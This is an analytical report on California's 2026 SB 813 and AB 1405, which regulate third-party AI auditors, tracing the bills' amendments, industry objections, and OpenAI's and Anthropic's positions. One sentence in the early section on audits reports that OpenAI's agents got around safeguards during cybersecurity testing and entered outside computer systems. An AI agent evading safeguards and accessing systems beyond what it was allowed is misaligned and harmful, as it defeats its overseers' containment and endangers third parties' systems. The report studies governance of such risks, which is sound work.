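# OpenAI and Anthropic support for California's 2026 third-party AI audit bills

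## What the two California laws do and what they leave voluntary

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the outside organizations that audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognize some of these organizations as experts in AI risk. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors to register before they check an AI system's compliance with state law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, endorsed them on the day of the signing. Such auditors might examine both companies, but neither law requires either company to hire one.

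### What an audit of an AI developer examines

AI companies already test their models and sometimes let outsiders test them. A tester gives the model tasks, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and records the output. An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a third party verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require material that the public never sees. The auditors would examine the inside of the model, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and governance records. They would also interview staff.

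The argument for auditing more than the model is that a model can pass every test and still sit on a server that thieves can break into, or belong to a company that pressed its safety team for an early sign-off. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole by one component an "abstraction error." They argue that risk comes from software, hardware and governance together, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. That summer, for example, OpenAI's agents got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Testing the public version of ChatGPT would have revealed little about how well OpenAI contained its own experiments.

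An audit is less useful the more often the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

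*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check corporate books, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's. The comparison is fair for the work auditors do but less so for the law, because companies listed on US stock exchanges must have their accounts audited.

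Both California laws define AI audits more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, the obvious state law is SB 53, a 2025 act that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its SB 53 framework would be a covered AI audit, but a study of whether one of its models could help someone make a pathogen probably would not be, unless it were tied to a legal duty.

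### SB 813: who counts as an expert

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation, reproduces the full text. Most of its requirements apply to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). By 1 January 2028, GovOps must work out how an AI auditor, which can be a firm, nonprofit, university or individual, becomes an "independent verification organization" (IVO). An IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The signed text creates no standards commission, contrary to some press reports and the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page.

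An applicant has to show its qualifications and address any criteria GovOps has published. It also has to list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and submit the documents GovOps needs to check the application.

GovOps writes the criteria themselves, after looking at existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must at least consider four things:

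- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the party it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that party or its affiliates.

That leaves the agency broad discretion to decide in 2027 how much expertise is enough and how deeply an IVO should be able to examine a developer's systems.

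The statute is more definite about payment. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. This doesn't stop an auditor from going easy on a client in the hope of getting next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't run through the audited company. SB 813 contains neither, though GovOps could partly address these concerns through its criterion on conflicts of interest.

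GovOps must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO with real access would hold secrets that other companies and governments would like to steal.

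While doing this work, the agency must convene working groups and report their findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could help shape the criteria for the organizations that later examine their employers. This is common in technical standard-setting, where industry has much of the knowledge, but it gives the companies a say that an audit mandate alone would not.

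A designated IVO reports every year to GovOps and the Legislature, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and notes any changes to its application, or to its governance and funding where these bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and material sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. SB 813 does not require the IVO to tell the state what it found at any developer.

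### Section 8898.4: no duty to be audited

Under section 8898.4, the last section of SB 813, no one who develops, deploys or operates an AI system has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of doing business in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, accurately called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong on this point, because the laws put requirements on auditors and a developer that never engages one breaks neither law.

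Unlike California, Illinois adopted a law in July that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a 1 July hearing, reports that the Illinois bill also gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the findings. California's two laws include neither requirement, so a developer there can choose to be audited, restrict what the auditor sees, and keep the report private.

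The two laws regulate auditors without requiring audits. The committee's analysis lists several California bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements, and it suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and with what accountability. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had made a similar point, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". If that diagnosis is right, a registry and a set of criteria remove the best argument against a later mandate. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that the laws are a first step toward future audit requirements. BSA, a software industry group, draws the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity, objecting that California is building its own regime while national and international standards are still being developed.

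One later event favors Gluck's reading. On 10 September, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 commits the state to a similar requirement for frontier developers, and the laws could stay as they are for years.

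Section 8898.4 also covers lawsuits alleging that a company's AI system caused harm. If an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The company can cite the audit as a sign that it took care, but it can still lose. An early draft would have gone further by presuming that certified developers took reasonable care. Failure to meet one of the standards does not create liability on its own.

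An audit by a firm without IVO status seems to qualify if the firm followed an identified standard, because the rule depends on the standard used rather than on who did the audit. The rule covers only suits over harm, so by its terms it would not apply if the state sued a developer for violating SB 53 without alleging that a model had hurt anyone.

### AB 1405: who may audit at all

IVO status is optional for auditors, but from 1 January 2029 AB 1405 will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit to be on the state's AI Auditor Registry. By that date, GovOps must open the registry on its website, set annual fees no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and provide a way for people to report misconduct. CalMatters, a California news organization, carries the final text, Chapter 178, in its bill tracker as *AB 1405* (2026).

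A laboratory can measure a model's hacking skills without registering if it isn't assessing legal compliance, so the Transparency Coalition's description of the law as a ban on any unregistered AI audit is too broad. The ban may still cover more than its drafters meant. The definition of an AI auditor refers to work on behalf of a third party, but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit. Read literally, it would require a developer's own compliance staff to register before auditing the controls that state law requires. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that, and GovOps can adopt regulations to settle the question.

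Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that cites the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The statute does not require auditors to pass an examination to register, and GovOps must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

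AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to use widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and to staff each audit with competent people. The auditor must give the audited company a signed report covering the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies and suitable remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. This requirement is important because auditors have no right of access, and it at least puts on record that a company withheld its records. The auditor must keep the documentation for ten years, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

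**Independence.** An auditor may not take the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditor also may not audit systems or controls that it designed or ran for the client, or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. They may do so as soon as it ends, because the final text dropped an earlier twelve-month ban. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditor and client.

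The enacted law does not impose a general duty on auditors to keep a client's secrets, although an earlier version did. Its only remaining provision on confidentiality lets auditors redact trade secrets from the operating procedure they file. Developers will have to protect their secrets by contract unless GovOps uses its power to add standards of professional conduct.

**Misconduct.** GovOps may investigate complaints against registered auditors. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, but the auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 itself sets no fines, and it names no penalty for selling covered AI audits without registering. Auditors may not silence or punish employees who report the auditor's own violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or GovOps. This provision does not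 protect employees who report alarming findings about the client.

Licensed accountants register like everyone else, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates the violations that GovOps refers to it.

### One compliance check in 2027, 2028 and 2029

Take a large frontier developer that wants an outsider to check whether it is complying with SB 53.

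In 2027 a developer can hire any auditor it likes, such as an accounting firm, a university group or a nonprofit that evaluates models. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but GovOps has until the end of the year to write the criteria, so there will probably be no IVOs to choose from, and the registry may be two years off. The developer pays the auditor on terms they agree between them, and neither law would stop it from promising a bonus for a clean report. If someone later sues over harm from one of its models, the developer can try to use the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence. Section 8898.4 helps the developer only if GovOps had already identified a standard and the auditor followed it.

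The criteria should be public by the start of 2028, but SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so a developer might find an IVO that spring or still be waiting in December. It can also use the previous year's auditor instead of an IVO. The developer still pays for the audit. It pays an IVO a market rate, and no part of the fee can depend on the findings. No such rule applies to a firm that is neither designated nor registered. In a suit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard now counts as relevant whichever kind of auditor carried it out, though the plaintiff's lawyers can still point to everything the auditor did not examine.

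From 1 January 2029, developers will have fewer auditors to choose from, because a check on SB 53 compliance is a covered AI audit, which only a registered auditor may sell or perform. AB 1405 does not exempt IVOs, so they will need to be registered as well as designated to do this work. Here too, the developer pays for the audit. SB 813 expressly bans IVOs from charging fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 has no express ban for auditors, but it is hard to see how such a fee could pass the conflict-of-interest test.

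Registration does not change the audit's formal standing in court, which is the same as in 2028. However, lawyers on both sides will be able to use a signed report listing deficiencies and gaps in access, along with up to ten years of supporting documents. A developer that does not want these records to exist can still decline to commission the audit in 2029, as it could in 2027.

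## How the bills changed before the companies endorsed them

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On 26 March Senator McNerney replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI models, and the Legislature kept revising it until two weeks before Newsom signed it. The versions, which CalMatters reproduces in its bill tracker, differ mainly in what developers would have received for letting outsiders examine their models and in how far the state itself would have defined safety.

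### 2025: certification as a defense in court

Under the March 2025 text, the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and for reducing specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting autonomously. The Attorney General could reject an applicant but not modify its plan, so the private bodies would have decided most of the details of what counted as safe.

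A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have pleaded certification as an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even when the plaintiff proves the rest of the case. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a developer whose model was certified at the time could have hurt people through carelessness and owed them nothing.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in April on condition of amendments, and the 1 May text weakened the reward for certification to a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless it found admissible evidence to the contrary. Anyone suing for negligence already has to show carelessness, so the presumption would have helped developers mostly where evidence of carelessness was hard to get. That might often be the case with frontier models, since the developer holds nearly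 all the records.

In return, a certified developer would have had to report incidents and the risks it detected to its MRO, protect whistleblowers, and correct faults or lose its certificate. Developers that never applied for certification would have had none of these obligations.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, which stopped it for the year. The committee had warned that the presumption might lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones. The Senate's final analysis, from August 2026, still includes this warning, although McNerney had removed the presumption almost eight months earlier. A reader who relies on that analysis could easily think the bill still contained that legal shield.

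### January 2026: a commission, and no legal reward

McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026 without any liability provision. He renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations, which a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside GovOps would designate. Commissioners could not work for an AI developer or directly own stock in AI companies. The commission would also compare safety standards and advise on what the state should require when it buys AI.

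IVOs would still certify models, but the obligations attached to a certificate grew somewhat. A developer would have had to disclose changes in risk after certification, for example when further training altered a model, and make any corrections the IVO prescribed. In return, it would have received a certificate to show customers and possibly an advantage in selling to the state. Frontier developers would probably have had little reason to volunteer. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the Senate that the framework "lacks clear incentives", according to the Senate's January floor analysis.

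Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored the bill. It compared IVOs to the private bodies that set accounting rules and rate green buildings, which in its view show that an industry can develop standards of its own within a framework set by the state. (The Senate's final analysis names McNerney as the bill's source, but the Assembly's floor analysis and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* both call Fathom the sponsor.)

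The January opponents were an unusual mix of business groups (TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce), a civil liberties group (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) and plaintiffs' lawyers (Consumer Attorneys of California). By July, the Assembly committee's list of opponents included neither the Foundation nor Consumer Attorneys. The lists don't include reasons, but plaintiffs' lawyers would obviously oppose a shield against injury suits, and their January position may have been left over from the 2025 text.

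### June 2026: two tiers of standards

On 16 June McNerney turned the commission into a body that would write standards. It moved to the Business and Consumer Services Agency and now had seven members. Two seats went to businesses that develop or deploy AI. The January text had barred employees of those businesses.

The commission would write a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for judging whether it substantially exceeded them. Ordinary auditors could apply the first, while IVOs would specialize in the second, which is why the Assembly committee's July analysis calls IVOs "effectively super-auditors".

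For a frontier developer, the minimum tier might have meant an official test of whether it was following its SB 53 framework. The advanced tier went much further, because the commission had to include criteria for whether a model's level of risk was appropriate given the harm it could do. A developer that passed could have told customers that its model beat a benchmark set by California. Developers didn't have to try for the advanced tier, but critics could have asked why they hadn't.

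At the 1 July hearing, McNerney accepted a rule on the use of audits as evidence in lawsuits, which remains in section 8898.4. The rule gave developers back a little of what they had lost in January. McNerney also let the Legislature appoint two of the seven commissioners, as Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, had asked.

Much of the support on file that summer was for parts of the bill that did not last. The philanthropic investor Omidyar Network praised the two tiers. The Alliance for Secure AI favored a standing body to update the standards, because technical rules written into a statute can be out of date before they take effect. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, wanted a central entity for AI policy. Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition also supported the bill.

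### The last week of August

McNerney's amendments of 24 August removed the commission and both tiers of standards. They narrowed GovOps's role to deciding who qualifies as an IVO, and added a clause saying that developers do not have to hire one. Earlier versions had not required developers to hire anyone either, so the clause mainly made this explicit.

The deletions mattered more because California would no longer define a safe frontier model. Developers lost the chance to earn an official mark of superior safety, but they also no longer risked failing an official benchmark. Cost was probably one reason for the change. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission's work would cost the agency tens of millions of dollars, partly because the agency would have to hire AI experts to turn a working group's advice into standards. The Chamber of Commerce had also argued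 that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

Two days later the bill changed again, in ways that affect what an audit can find and who can afford to perform one. The 24 August text defined a covered AI audit as one that assessed whether a system met the minimum safety or security requirements necessary to comply with state law. The 26 August text replaced this with the final definition, which shifts the auditor's focus from the model to the company's internal controls.

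The other change concerned IVOs' financial independence. The 24 August definition of an IVO ruled out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party under assessment. The final text dropped "financial" and expressly allowed market-rate fees. Read strictly, the earlier wording might have excluded any auditor that relied on fees from frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them to audit. The amendment made the scheme workable, but it also accepted that audited companies would pay their auditors.

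Both houses passed this version on 30 August. The main votes on SB 813 were:

| Date | Body | Ayes–noes | What the bill then proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10–0 | Certification with legal protection |
| 22 January 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–2 | Commission and certification |
| 27 January 2026 | Senate | 31–7 | Commission and certification |
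| 1 July 2026 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–2 | Commission and two tiers of standards |
| 13 August 2026 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | Commission and two tiers of standards |
| 30 August 2026 | Assembly | 67–6 | Designation of IVOs only |
| 30 August 2026 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 37–0 | Designation of IVOs only |

No senator voted against the final bill, whereas seven had opposed the January version. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the last vote as 39–0 in its list of roll calls but 37–0 in the bill's dated history, and CalMatters' copy of the history also has 37–0.

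### AB 1405: from enrollment to registration

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's bill kept its basic design throughout. The version she introduced in February 2025 would have required AI auditors to enroll with GovOps from January 2027, pay a fee and disclose how they worked. It covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis noted that no such requirement existed yet, so the enrollment rules would not have applied to any audits until the Legislature passed one.

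The final registry also covers compliance audits that developers commission voluntarily, so AB 1405 matters even if California never requires frontier developers to be audited. Auditors got two more years to prepare, until 2029.

The changes gave developers a public list of auditors with stated methods but removed the duty of confidentiality in the 2025 text. That duty would have barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed cases such as a subpoena or an official inquiry.

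In June 2026 Bauer-Kahan and McNerney announced that they would advance the two bills together. For a time, SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the signed version has no such condition.

### Why earlier audit mandates failed

California legislators had tried several times to require audits outright. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits of frontier developers' risk assessments and safeguards. Amendments removed audit requirements from SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on AI in health care. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, another chatbot bill, which had required audits in an earlier version.

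SB 53 is the closest case for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual third-party audits of whether large developers were following their own safety protocols, according to *SB 53* (2025), its staff analysis for a July hearing. Auditors would have had access to any materials they reasonably needed, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the Legislature cut it before passing the bill.

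The same committee's analysis of SB 813 traced these failures mainly to the lack of rules for auditors. Its evidence was a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations argued that auditors needed credentials, independence and a duty to protect trade secrets.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The trade associations wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, the bill meant to supply such rules, even though its 2025 text already had provisions on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. At least some of the resistance was to the audits themselves, so better rules for auditors would not remove it.

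### The trade associations' objections

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) made the fullest case against the near-final bill in its letter of 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). BSA welcomed the previous day's amendments, including the removal of the commission, but still opposed the bill.

BSA pointed out that SB 813 does not require an independent verification organization (IVO) to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. The state might therefore give official approval to organizations that vary widely in quality.

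The Assembly's April 2025 analysis of AB 1405 had answered an earlier form of this objection by noting that AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring software. That answer is weak for frontier models, because checking a hiring tool for bias differs from judging whether a company could lose control of a model. The analysis also gives a better reply: developers' testing of their own systems is equally unregulated, so anyone who distrusts outside auditors because the field is immature has the same reason to distrust the companies' own assurances.

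In 2025, BSA objected to audit mandates partly because the field lacked a framework for auditors' professional conduct. In 2026, it objected to building a framework before the Legislature had decided which uses of AI need an audit. If the Legislature accepted both objections, it could take neither step first. BSA's complaint about qualifications is stronger. GovOps could address it by writing strict criteria, but the statute doesn't guarantee that it will.

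Business groups raised concerns about a California-only regime. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were developing similar schemes, and that companies could face incompatible ideas of best practice. The Chamber thought the cost would fall hardest on small and medium-sized businesses. BSA wanted California to rely on international bodies, one of which has published more than 20 AI standards.

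Removing the state's own standards on 24 August resolved much of this. GovOps must also align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and try to avoid making companies repeat work they have done for similar requirements elsewhere. BSA correctly replied that "to the extent practicable" leaves the agency free to diverge.

Fathom saw the risk of fragmentation differently, arguing that because states recognize each other's professional credentials, California's model could become a national standard in practice if Congress did not act. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House that June also proposed licensing IVOs, and would have gone further by requiring large frontier developers to retain one.

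BSA's last major objection was to the rule that a court may treat an audit as relevant when someone sues over harm. If audits help defendants, companies may feel they have to buy them even though the scheme is officially voluntary. BSA asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. It also complained that the bill does not specify how a standard becomes "identified" for use in court.

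The statute partly addresses this objection, since neither an audit nor a missed standard decides a case by itself. But the 26 August amendments did not add the clause BSA wanted, and the process for identifying standards is still vague. The amendments did less to resolve this objection than the other two. Whether it counts against the law depends on what one wants the law to do. For someone who wants frontier developers audited, mild pressure from the courts is useful, especially since the Legislature had removed every stronger incentive.

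BSA's preferred alternative was to require risk management programs and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Companies carry these out themselves, so outsiders could not use them to check whether a developer's account of its own safety was accurate.

### OpenAI's membership of BSA

In a 25 August letter, the trade association BSA asked McNerney to abandon the approach. A footnote to the letter lists OpenAI, but not Anthropic, as a BSA member. Five days later, the Senate's final analysis listed BSA as the only organization opposing SB 813, with Anthropic, Encode and Fathom in support. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 9 September.

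This is weak evidence that OpenAI itself opposed the bill in August. BSA has 44 members, most of which sell business software rather than train frontier models, and the letter presents its objections as the association's own. Another member, EY, is an accounting firm that might profit from selling AI audits. The footnote does establish that OpenAI's endorsement went against the position its trade association had taken on nearly the same text.

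## Anthropic's path to its August 2026 endorsement

Anthropic was asking for outside checks on AI models three years before it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. It then changed its position more than once on how much outside checking the law should require. By August 2026 it wanted mandatory testing and a government power to stop dangerous releases, but neither bill contains these measures.

### 2023 and 2024: build the tests first

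In June 2023, Anthropic (2023) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that external red teaming should be a precondition for releasing advanced AI systems. Red teaming means attacking a system to expose its dangerous behavior. The company also wanted third-party auditors who understood machine learning and could protect a developer's intellectual property. It wanted their assessments to be light enough not to undermine US competitiveness.

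In March 2024, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* replaced the earlier demand with a prediction that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing before wide deployment. The company thought it was too early to say what the tests should be. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for testing its models and deciding whether to deploy them, but it called such policies insufficient because they rely on the decisions of single private companies. It argued that testing had to be broadly trusted and apply to every frontier developer.

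Anthropic outlined a two-stage process in which a developer would first run a fast automated screen on its model, tuned to raise false alarms rather than miss real dangers. Anything the screen flagged would then go through slower, more thorough testing, probably led by human experts. Anthropic wanted the law to require only a small set of tests. It saw national security as the clearest place for outside testers to start, for example by checking whether a model could speed up work on biological weapons.

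Anthropic was cautious because tests that are easy to run but measure safety badly would achieve nothing, and accurate tests that are hard to run would favor rich developers. Regulations are also difficult to remove once passed, so Anthropic said it would advocate the "minimal viable policy". The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, since the rules would bind the company.

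Anthropic said a working regime needs both trusted tests and trusted third parties to administer them and audit developers' own testing procedures. California's 2026 laws deal almost entirely with the third parties. Someone who still held Anthropic's 2024 view could therefore support both laws without wanting to require developers to undergo audits.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, did include such a duty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote two public letters about the bill. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes the August letter, in which Amodei praised the bill for giving companies a reason to write good safety protocols by tying their liability to them. But he also listed the concern that "concerning aspects of pre-harm enforcement are preserved in auditing and GovOps."

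Pre-harm enforcement means the state acts against a developer before its model has hurt anyone. Mandatory audits make this easier because an auditor can find a weak safeguard long before it fails. The 2026 laws let GovOps discipline auditors but give it no new power over developers, so they avoid most of what Amodei objected to.

Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 by pointing to Anthropic's experience with its own policy. He wrote that when safety requirements are a fixed list, items that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are never listed. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when this happens, but amending a statute is much harder.

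### 2025: disclosure without audits

In 2025 Anthropic mainly asked legislators to require disclosure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed that large developers write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks. In its response to the draft report of Newsom's working group on frontier AI, Anthropic again stressed transparency and mentioned that it already used outside testing to supplement its own.

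On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic (2025) contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that, without a legal requirement, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also said SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, which suggests that compliance would cost Anthropic little.

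In the endorsement, Anthropic said that frontier AI safety was best handled at the federal level, "instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached agreement. That December, after SB 53 had become law, it similarly called for a federal transparency framework to make the rules consistent across the country.

Anthropic's summary of SB 53 did not mention the annual audits proposed in an earlier version, and Anthropic did not ask to restore them when it suggested ways to build on the law. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, and it worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic disliked the audit requirement, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was due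 to hear the bill three days later, and a supporter has good reasons not to reopen negotiations at that stage. Still, a year before it endorsed SB 813, Anthropic was willing to praise a frontier AI bill whose audit requirement had been removed.

### June 2026: from disclosure to binding rules

In an essay published in June 2026, Amodei argues that disclosure was the right approach earlier but no longer is. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but could not see exactly how. A law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrow rules. Amodei adds a more practical reason: modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "felt like all that was possible"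 while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology.

He argues for moving on because the evidence has arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That figure comes from Anthropic's summary of its proposals, which has the same title as the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The summary concludes that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

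Mythos is strong evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei is more tentative about other dangers. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind". One could argue that his own earlier standard supports binding rules on cyber risk now and disclosure for other risks until they are clearer. He would presumably reply that Congress can take several years to act and AI can change completely in that time. I think that reply is right, but it also applied in 2024, when he was more worried about legislating early.

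The essay takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model for regulation. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for its level of risk in four areas:

- cybersecurity;
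- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

If that assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He thinks governments may need harsher measures later if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

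Either a government agency or private organizations could do the testing. The government would authorize and inspect the private organizations, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". SB 813's IVOs are similar, but under Amodei's scheme a developer must submit to testing and can lose the right to release its model.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on the tests. Aircraft regulators can use engineering standards refined over decades of flights and accident investigations. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control of an AI system, so a model could pass the early tests and still be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its detailed proposal, where it calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" and says that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

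Anthropic's position also changed less in June than Amodei's essay suggests. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires annual audits, before it passed the legislature in May. Amodei classes that bill as transparency legislation in his essay. Anthropic had therefore already accepted mandatory audits, and the larger change in June was to connect a third party's findings to a power to stop a release.

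### The framework's terms for evaluators

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published alongside the essay and wrote mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's computing threshold is ten times higher. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator.

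Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting a review would have to be free of major conflicts of interest. To qualify, they would certify their independence, which might involve disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Anthropic suggests but does not insist on a cooling-off period before an evaluator's staff can take certain jobs, and AB 1405 does not require one.

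The evaluator would see unredacted versions of the developer's latest risk report and of its system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and test results. It would also get access to the developer's most capable models and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions. California's laws guarantee none of this, though the list still leaves out the governance records and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues want. An evaluator working under Anthropic's terms would start from the developer's own account of the risks. If the developer had left something out of even the unredacted report, the evaluator would have to notice the gap and ask. (Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit evaluator METR seems to go further, since Anthropic describes it as "employee-like access".)

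The framework differs most from the California laws on the evaluator's right to publish. AB 1405 lets the client keep an audit report private. Under the framework, the evaluator would publish a review of whether the risk report gave enough information, was rigorously reasoned and had only appropriate redactions. The review would also state any disagreement with the report's key claims, especially about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential matters such as a model's architecture or national security information, but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review.

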